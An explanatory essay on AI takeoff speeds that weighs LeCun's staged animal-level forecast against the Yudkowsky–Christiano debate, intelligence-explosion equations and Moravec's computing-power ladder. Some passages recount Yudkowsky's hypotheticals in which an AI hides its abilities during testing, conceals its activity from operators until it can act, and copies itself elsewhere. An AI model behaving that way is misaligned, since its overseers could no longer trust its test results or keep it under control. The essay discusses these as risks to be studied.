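# Would AI pass through animal-level stages? Fast and gradual takeoff and the idea of one intelligence scale

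## The claim and the two questions inside it

The staged-progress claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) will reach the level of simple animals first, then that of cleverer animals, and only then that of people. In its most concrete form, engineers build a machine as clever as a mouse, some years later one as clever as a dog, and some years later still one as clever as a person. They use the years in between to study what they have built and make it safe.

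The best-known researcher to hold this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent twelve years at Meta. According to The Decoder's *Here's how we get to superhuman AI, according to Meta's Yann LeCun*, he expects systems comparable to a mouse or a rat first, then systems comparable to a dog or a crow. Engineers would adjust the guardrails along the way, and one day people would realise that the machines were smarter than them in almost every area.

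The claim bears on an older argument about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how long this would take. Hanson expected a change lasting decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected something between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for the gradual side, though he still gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The staged-progress claim is mostly about what kinds of weaker machine will exist in the years before takeoff, and whether anyone will have learned from them.

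### Four parts

The claim bundles four statements, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Ordering: animals, people and machines all have a place on one scale of intelligence, so it makes sense to ask whether a given machine is above or below a dog.
2. Sequence: AI development visits the animal points on that scale in order, before it gets to the human point.
3. Duration: AI stays near each point long enough for people to notice where it is.
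4. Warning: the stages give people time to learn how to control the machines that come next.

Yudkowsky accepts the ordering but rejects the conclusion, because he disputes the duration, at least of the stage people care about most. He places the mouse, the average person and Einstein on one scale, with the mouse far from the two humans and the humans very close together. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the gap between the mouse and the average person as "immeasurably greater" than the gap between the average person and Einstein. If people take up so little of the scale, a machine climbing it at a steady pace would cross the whole human range almost at once.

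The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object at a much earlier step. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and complain that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat it as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If they are right, AI can't be ranked against animals, so ordering fails, and one cannot state sequence or duration in terms of mice and dogs. Warning could survive in another form, because people can learn from a weaker machine whether or not it resembles an animal.

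Sequence does not follow from ordering either. The Wright brothers, in Yudkowsky's example, did not take the last aeroplane that failed and give it four times the wingspan. They built the first one that could fly at all. One can rank aircraft by performance perfectly well, and the ranking does not oblige inventors to stop at every point on it. (The example is less clean than it looks, since gliders had carried people through the air for years before the Wrights added an engine.)

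Even a stage that lasts a decent length of time can pass unnoticed. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year and people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about an improvement on some test. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. The rate of progress is the same in both years, but only the second change is widely noticed.

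### The machines in question

Most of the present argument concerns language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then adapt them to answer questions, write software or operate other programs. In training, an algorithm adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, a little at a time, so that its outputs get better by some measure. Developers now do much of this training after the initial round of prediction, to refine the model for particular tasks. The second International AI Safety Report attributes a growing share of recent gains to this "post-training", according to the extracts in *AI Safety* (2026).

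Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in arithmetic operations. One way to say which animal's level a machine has reached is to compare its compute with that of the animal's brain. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year for fourteen years, which compounds to a factor of more than 200 million.

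The other way is to look at what the machine can do. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark scores are easy to compare but rather hard to interpret. The safety report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

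Skill at one task also differs from ability across many. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess and nothing else. Its successors are far stronger. Shah and colleagues give the best chess program of 2024 a rating of 3643, against a peak of 2882 for Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, which implies an expected score of 98.8% for the program against him. Language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, were much weaker at any one task but could translate, answer questions and do basic arithmetic without a separate program for each. Deep Blue has no obvious place on a line from mouse to person, because it plays chess better than nearly everyone who has ever lived but is worse than a mouse at finding food in a field. It has an ability profile, a separate level for each kind of task, and placing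 it on a single scale requires reducing that profile to one number.

The same difficulty is much greater for the systems of late 2026. Language models now work for long stretches on their own, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But the safety report described performance as "jagged" in February, because leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. Robots are further behind. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August that the biggest bottleneck for AI in physical bodies is poor generalisation, meaning that skills do not carry over well to new situations, according to 上观新闻's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

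People can read this combination in opposite ways. LeCun judges AI by its physical abilities, and in a December 2025 podcast interview, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he says the hard problem is reaching the level of a dog, rather than getting from there to a person. A mathematician who has just watched a machine settle an open problem may find it odd to hear that the machine is not yet at a dog's level.

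### Speed and staging

How fast AI improves is a separate question from whether it passes through animal-like levels on the way. All four combinations of answers are coherent, though people often argue as if gradual progress must pass through these levels and fast progress must skip them.

| | Gradual | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Staged | Mouse-level machines, then dog-level, then human-level, with years at each | The same kind of ladder, with about a year between chimpanzee-level and human-level |
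| Unstaged | Chess programs, which improved for four decades and matched no animal on the way | One discovery that turns weak systems into vastly stronger ones, much as the atomic bomb had no slightly worse forerunner |

LeCun's forecast belongs in the staged and gradual cell. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* supplies an example for the staged and fast cell. If animal evolution took 500 million years, the seven million or so since the human and chimpanzee lines split are 1.4% of it. The same fraction of AI's history, from the mid-1950s to the early 2020s, is a little under a year. The comparison is not usable as a forecast, because there is no good reason to think the two histories run at matching speeds, and the essay itself presents it as very unlikely and forced. But it shows that AI could pass through every level in order and still leave a legislature no time to hold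 hearings. A chimpanzee-level machine would probably also do little for the economy, so anyone watching economic statistics for that stage would miss it.

Chess is the clearest example of progress that was gradual but did not pass through animal-level stages. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) describes about four decades in which programs beat increasingly good players, from beginners to Kasparov. Mice do not play chess, so there was no mouse level to pass through, and the levels the programs did pass through were all levels of human skill. Christiano also expects progress to be gradual in general, because whoever can build something impressive today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would already have been worth having. This argument is about usefulness and does not depend on any comparison with animals.

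In the remaining cell, unstaged and fast, weaker systems give little idea of what is coming. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts a sharp takeoff in which a far more powerful kind of AI, needing much less compute, appears suddenly in an unprepared world. The argument is that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet, and that the human brain proves this core exists. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* sketches a similar world, in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between. Yudkowsky compares this to the atomic bomb, which a country either has or does not have.

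In this debate, a "gradual" takeoff usually means that weaker systems have already changed the world a great deal before the strongest ones arrive, which can happen within a few years. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that a single pattern of growth can produce a fast takeoff if it is steep enough, without any break in the curve. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, base their safety plan on this distinction between continuity and speed. They assume that general capabilities will not leap ahead while inputs such as compute and research effort rise fairly gradually. But they assume no limit on progress per calendar year, because AI that automates research could make the inputs grow much faster. A developer could therefore see every intermediate system in order but have very little time with each.

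### Weaker systems to learn from

These questions matter because the answers affect whether people will get to practise on weaker systems before they have to manage very strong ones. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, as a single moment when toy systems became world-changing ones. If that were right, developers could practise for the moment only by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, which is why OpenAI at first held back its 2019 model GPT-2. The company now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

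LeCun reasons similarly. In remarks reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he expects AI to become safe by "iterative refinement", as cars and airliners did, and compares worrying about the control of superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. According to Shah and colleagues, continuous progress lets developers test their methods as they go and plan for the next few steps up in scale instead of for arbitrarily powerful machines. If takeoff is sudden, researchers have to prepare all the necessary theory in advance, without trial and error.

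Only LeCun's version of this reasoning mentions animals. The others require a series of weaker systems similar enough to the stronger ones for people to learn something from them. A dog-level machine could be one of these, but so could a language model slightly worse than next year's. Evidence that AI won't pass through animal-level stages is therefore not necessarily evidence that stronger systems will arrive without warning.

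Warning may not make a takeoff safe, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which represents only its author's views. It objects that "continuous" normally means "in line with the earlier trend", not "slow", and that being able to predict events is little comfort if the prediction is that they will be insane. The response accuses OpenAI of forecasting centuries of change within a few years while calling the process manageable. This slightly overstates OpenAI's wording, which has the transformation starting within a few years and sets no date for its end, but the objection to treating continuity as safety still holds.

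*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts a related point in symbols. Let C_AI(t) be the capability of AI at time t and C_control(t) the capability of the safeguards, both on one fixed scale, and let the gap between them be

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap G grows whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control, even if both curves are smooth. A growing gap does not prove that control will fail, since the gap may still be small and AI can also improve testing and defence. The formula also makes the large assumption that two very different things can be measured on one scale. Still, it shows that smooth progress can leave safeguards further behind.

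An AI at a given stage may also mislead the people studying it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It wants to destroy humanity and thinks it needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon. Its best plan is to spend a year pretending to be less intelligent than it is, and during that year its developers would collect reassuring test results.

Even without deception, lessons may fail to carry over from one level to the next. OpenAI concedes that what it learns from earlier models is useful but not definitive for later ones. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes the stronger claim that intelligence has thresholds, where a little more of the same ingredient has a very different effect, and uses chimpanzees as its example. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and the biggest visible difference is that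 the human brain is three or four times larger, yet years of careful work with chimpanzees would not have led anyone to expect a moon landing.

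## What "fast" and "gradual" takeoff mean

The oldest argument for a fast takeoff comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, quote the passage, in which Good concludes that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

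Good gave no timescale there. His argument makes it plausible that the second machine would be better than the first, but each further improvement might be harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, the explosion fizzles out.

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was largely about the timescale. Hanson pictured many people improving many technologies, with each invention building on earlier ones, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Industrialisation did not happen on any single day. He also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky thought that more compute, along with the AIs' own contributions, would very quickly make AIs far more capable than people.

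He later made the point with Moore's law, the trend by which the density of transistors on a chip doubled about every year and a half. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he asked whether anyone would still expect the next generation of chips to take a year and a half if the engineers thought a million times faster, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds. The time between generations reflects how much thought people put into the problem, so it should shrink if they think faster. It wouldn't shrink a millionfold, because factories and experiments would then limit the speed of progress.

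The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by elapsed time in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Later writers use "fast" more loosely, for anything up to several months. Bostrom measures the time from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, and both points are hard to locate. For example, a system that proves new theorems but fails at simple-looking tasks has no obvious date on which it reached human level.

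### Timing takeoff by economic growth

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) avoids this problem by defining takeoff in terms of the economy instead of the machine. It calls a takeoff "slow", or gradual, if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, six or seven times today's rate, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

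By this test, growth in world output has mostly been gradual, including during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two candidates, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a likelier one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Estimates of output for those periods are little better than guesses.

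Christiano's essay has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". The heading makes sense if we compare two worlds where superintelligent AI arrives on the same date. In the fast world, life is fairly normal until shortly before that date. In the gradual world, weaker AI has already been doubling the economy every few years, so more has changed by any given day before the arrival. "Slow" describes how progress speeds up over time, and someone who takes it to mean "later" will underestimate how soon life stops being normal.

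The result depends on holding the arrival date of superintelligence fixed. Yudkowsky objected that people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so the big changes they predict also come later. Both comparisons are correct, because his counts from the present rather than back from a fixed arrival date.

A takeoff that passes Christiano's test can still feel very sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* supposes that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. In the four years before that, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, so the total rose from about 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall from a full doubling. This takeoff counts as gradual under the test, even though AI goes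 from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead measures the time from AI that could do 20% of the work people do, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. He guessed that the second kind of AI would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as the first, most likely around ten thousand times. In the model, rising investment and AI's own help with research make effective compute grow faster and faster. His central estimate for the time between the two kinds of AI was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI probably following within another year.

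"Could do" matters because Davidson counts what AI is able to do and ignores how long firms and regulators take to allow it. His calendar dates are now outdated. He guessed that the rush of investment would begin around 2034, but it began about a decade earlier.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage and disliked the test itself (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until an AI killed everybody within seconds, so economists would never record a year of spectacular growth. He thought output would stay on trend partly because technology is often not what holds it back. By his account, people could already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything.

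This is a good objection to using world output as a warning signal, but a weaker one to Christiano's view of the technology. AI could improve steadily for years while legal and institutional barriers limited its use, and Christiano's test would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved gradually.

Christiano argued that before an incredibly intelligent AI there will be a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would come first. His main objection was that being almost as good doesn't imply having almost as much impact. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but useless as a source of power. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing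 other methods. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth of Amazon, suggesting that there isn't one.

He added that smooth improvement in an AI can abruptly change what it does. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity from its operators has reason to behave well and wait. Once it improves by a few more percentage points and can hide everything, it has reason to act.

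Christiano had already addressed some of this in his essay. He argued that companies try to make useful products, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody has probably already made that change. Evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, which he thinks is why small changes to an ape's brain could have such large effects. He also argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre kind will already speed up research, so the acceleration should be gradual.

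Yudkowsky answered with a story in which a laboratory lets an AI work on its own design, gets excited, and gives the resulting AI ten times the computing power. The next version learns to hide its abilities and copies itself elsewhere. He offered the story as one way smooth inputs could produce a sudden output, and warned readers not to treat it as his forecast.

Events since then favour Christiano on the narrow point that mediocre self-improvers come first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the AI company Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. So there was a stage when AI did a little of the work, and outsiders could read about it, though that stage lasted only a few months.

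### How often technologies jump

Both men argued largely from examples. Christiano preferred chess programs, ships and world output, and Yudkowsky preferred Bitcoin, the atomic bomb and AlphaGo, which broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Anyone can find more examples for either side, so a systematic count is more useful.

AI Impacts tried to measure how large sudden jumps in progress were. Its researchers took a measure such as the height of the tallest building, extended the past trend, and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. They called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years, large if it was worth at least 100, and robust if it lay clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend.

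AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps, 39 of them large, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* adds that another five produced robust moderate jumps, and that the other 48 departed from trends too unclear to make the departure remarkable.

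The Pyramid of Djoser, from about 2650 BC, is one of the ten. It was 62.5 metres tall, whereas the tallest structures before it had taken some seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. At that rate, about a millimetre a year, each extra metre counts as almost nine centuries of progress. Measuring jumps in years of past progress therefore makes them look enormous in fields that had hardly been moving. AI has been moving quickly for more than a decade, so a jump equal to a hundred years at its recent pace would be far more extreme than the pyramid was for building.

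The counts also don't measure how common jumps are, because the researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Many of these came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). A follow-up, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, considered 50 technologies and found 12 with apparently big jumps. If a third of those survived closer study, 4 in 50, or 8%, would have a large and robust jump, though its author suspects that 8% is too high. Grace (2020) warns that much of the underlying data is somewhat unreliable, but she expects the broad picture to hold.

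A figure of a few per cent supports Christiano's view that progress is normally gradual, but it is high enough that plans should allow for a jump in AI.

### The feedback loop in symbols

A takeoff does not need a jump in order to be fast. Good's loop can produce one from ordinary improvements, provided they compound quickly enough, and economists have a standard equation for asking whether they would. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. Let R be research effort. Then, apart from a constant,

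dS/dt = S^(1−b) · R^a.

The exponent a describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a is smaller, the speedup is less than double because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With R held constant, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(−b), so a larger b means that growth slows more as software improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this form to a 1995 theory of economic growth by Charles Jones.

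While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, R becomes proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Substituting R = kS gives

dS/dt = c · S^(1+a−b), with c = k^a,

and dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(1/S) · dS/dt = c · S^(a−b).

If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as software improves. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = a/b. At r = 1 the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential, and below 1 the growth rate falls. Each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before.

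Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5, so that r = 2, and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, times as long as the one before. If b is 1.25 instead, r = 0.8 and each doubling takes 2^0.25, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of S | Months at r = 2 | Months at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Third | 3.0 | 8.5 |
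| Fourth | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| First five together | 16.9 | 43.7 |

At r = 2, the infinite series of doublings takes a total of 6/(1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. The tenth doubling takes eight days, and by then software is about a thousand times better than at the start. In the equation, S becomes infinite at about 20 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being true before then. At r = 0.8, software keeps improving indefinitely, but ever more slowly.

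The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but progress can be fast even while it is slowing. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They call this a "fizzle", though it might seem fast to people living through it.

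Chan and colleagues put historical estimates into the same equation, with a = 1.40, b = 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. Their value of a is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and Ord gives 1 as the upper limit for this exponent. Keeping the same r but setting a = 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23, which is not a big difference for a legislature.

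### What the equation leaves out

Research on AI needs computers as well as researchers. A new algorithm is only a guess until someone has trained a model with it, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time queueing. Economists capture this by combining labour L and compute C, both set to 1 today, in a formula such as

pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is negative, each input is a bottleneck for the other. If L grows without limit while C stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2^5, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives this limit as about a thirtyfold speedup in software progress, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

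Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. A bottleneck that limited the speed-up to thirtyfold would rule out the infinite curve, but a year of software progress would still fit into twelve days, which would leave people little time to react.

A tighter limit applies if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion in that case. Researchers could instead test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Eth and Davidson say OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect AI researchers to design better experiments and waste fewer of them. Companies have published little of the data needed to tell whether this would be enough.

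Training also takes time. Runs for the largest models can last three months or more, so in the example with r = 2, the fourth doubling would already have to take less time than one such run. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, an unlimited number of runs fits into 20 months, or into eight months if each takes 75% as long.

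Ord doubts that this can go on for long. He calls the time each round of the loop takes the generation time, and proves that S can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, however small, S cannot do this, no matter how much each round adds. He thinks such a minimum is likely. He finds it plausible that growth would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over the work, settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off.

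How far the acceleration goes before levelling off depends on physical limits. Fixed hardware can support only so much intelligence, and r must fall below 1 as software approaches that limit. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software alone could improve effective compute by a factor of about 10^13 before then, which they equate with roughly four leaps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Better chips and more chip factories would add to these gains, but with longer delays, since producing a new chip design in quantity takes many months and building a factory takes years. So if software stalls, a slower loop through hardware could still accelerate.

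### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The table gives the main results. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model of AI automation that takes r as an input.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, from the research group Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
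| Eth and Davidson, from Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with compute held fixed | none | about 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI software of all kinds | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| *GATE* | Software in several fields | 1.25 | not given |
| Chan and colleagues | Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but they are not independent, because most of the table relies on Epoch AI's data. The last row draws on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill, who themselves work with Epoch AI and call the data and assumptions in this debate "shakier than most people realize". Chan and colleagues report three 90% intervals for those subfields, and only one is entirely above 1, starting at 1.07.

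The measurements also have known faults. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by the number of people who publish in a field, which is a crude substitute for the work they do. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger machines, and r would be lower with compute held fixed. Eth and Davidson lowered their best guess from 1–4 to 0.5–2 for roughly this reason. Most estimates also leave out the improvements that developers make after initial training, which have been large, and including them would raise r.

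On the evidence so far, r could easily be on either side of 1. Shah and colleagues read the earlier data as compatible with explosive growth but inconclusive. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software explosion between 30% and 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no deliberate slowdown. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates a chance of about 60% that the loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a chance of about 20% that it compresses more than ten. AI researchers in general have been more doubtful. In a survey that Shah and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

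### What S measures

In the simplest version, S counts how many equally able AI researchers a given stock of computers can run. A thousandfold rise in S means a thousand times as many researchers, each no cleverer than before. Ord remarks that the equation then describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion". The term "intelligence explosion" instead suggests a machine rising through levels of intelligence.

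Eth and Davidson account for cleverer systems only by converting them into the same unit. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling of S if it adds as much to research output as running twice as many copies would. Chan and colleagues use a similar conversion but call it potentially questionable, because mediocre researchers, however many there are, may not be able to replace one genius. If so, the equation understates the benefit of better software.

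Ord avoids measuring intelligence directly because even a correct ranking would not determine the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength. Whether machine intelligence is accelerating therefore depends on the units, and nobody has agreed on units for general intelligence.

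The argument about speed depends only on research output, so it needs neither such units nor a scale that includes animals. A machine with just the abilities of a dog would add nothing to R, because it could not do AI research. But a system that writes good code can add a great deal, even if it cannot find its way around a kitchen. The loop could therefore start before any machine had matched all of a dog's abilities.

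## Animal levels measured by brain size and computing power

One way to define "mouse-level" exactly is by a machine's size, regardless of what it can do. In this hardware sense, a machine is at mouse level if it performs as many operations per second as a mouse's brain, or if it has as many adjustable connections. These figures are known for computers but have to be estimated for brains, and the method used to convert nerve tissue into equivalent computation largely determines which animal a given machine matches.

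### Moravec's calculation

The best-known conversion comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well enough to compare it with computer vision programs that do the same job. His calculation has four steps.

1. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, about ten times a second in each. That makes 10 million detections a second.
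2. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and a human brain about 1,500 grams, which is 75,000 times as much.
4. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 75,000 gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounds this up to 100 million, or 10^14 instructions per second.

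The weakest part is the scaling by weight, which assumes that a gram of brain does as much useful calculation as a gram of retina. If it does, each gram provides 50,000 MIPS, and an animal's computing power can be calculated from the weight of its brain. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, so it would have about 20,000 MIPS. Moravec allowed 100,000 MIPS for his "mouselike" robot, which by his own rule is closer to the figure for a rat.

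He then laid out four generations of "universal robots", machines that could do almost any simple physical job with the right program.

| Animal | MIPS | Date | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Follow programs for chores, without adapting |
| Mouse | 100,000 | not given | Learn from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 5 million | not given | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world |
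| Human | 100 million | 2040 | Abstract and reason |

Moravec's figures put numbers on the staged-progress claim. The steps from lizard to mouse, mouse to monkey and monkey to human multiply computing power by 20, 50 and 20, so steady exponential growth would space the levels roughly equally in time. If power doubles every two years, the mouse level comes about nine years after the lizard level, the monkey level about eleven years after that, and the human level about nine years later still. Starting with the lizard level in 2010, that gives 2019, 2030 and 2039, which fits Moravec's own date for the last generation.

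Moravec expected that only robots would have to pass through the animal levels, not all of AI. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that conventional reasoning programs would improve separately and become "quite superhuman" by the 2030s, when engineers would combine them with robots that already perceived and moved well. A program that can prove theorems but can't clear a table is therefore consistent with his view. He thought that reasoning was easier for machines than perception, an observation now called Moravec's paradox.

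### The robots that arrived

Moravec changed the ladder's dates as he rewrote it. A year after the version above, Moravec (2000) postponed the lizard stage by a decade in *Robots*.

| Version | Reptile | Small mammal | Monkey | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2000–2010 | 2010–2020 | 2020–2030 | 2030–2040 |
| 1999 | 2010 | not given | not given | 2040 |
| 2000 | 2020 | by 2030, including larger mammals | not given | mid-century |

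Between 1991 and 2000, the predicted date of the reptile stage moved ten to twenty years later, so the stage seemed at least as far off in 2000 as it had in 1991. The estimate of the computing power it needed also rose, from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999 and tens of thousands in 2000.

By 2010, robot vacuum cleaners were selling in the millions, but most of them navigated by bumping into things. The PR2, a research robot about the size of a person, took about 25 minutes to pick up and fold an unfamiliar towel. By 2020, the better vacuum cleaners could map a home, plan their routes and empty themselves into a larger bin. Moravec had predicted almost exactly this product for 2010. Boston Dynamics was also selling Spot, a four-legged robot that climbs stairs and crosses rough ground, mainly for inspecting industrial sites, but nobody was selling a universal robot of any generation.

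A shortage of computing power does not explain this, because ordinary desktop processors had passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010. The abilities also came out of the predicted order. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation until it could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. Learning from simulated rehearsal was supposed to define the monkey stage, yet robots that year still couldn't do the household chores expected at the lizard stage.

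Moravec said it would count against his view if robots with enough computing power to match a whole brain still lacked some animal skill. Scientists would then, he wrote, have to find out what brains have that computers lack. LeCun thinks robots have reached this point. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he pointed out in 2026 that there are still no domestic robots and no machine that can do what a house cat does.

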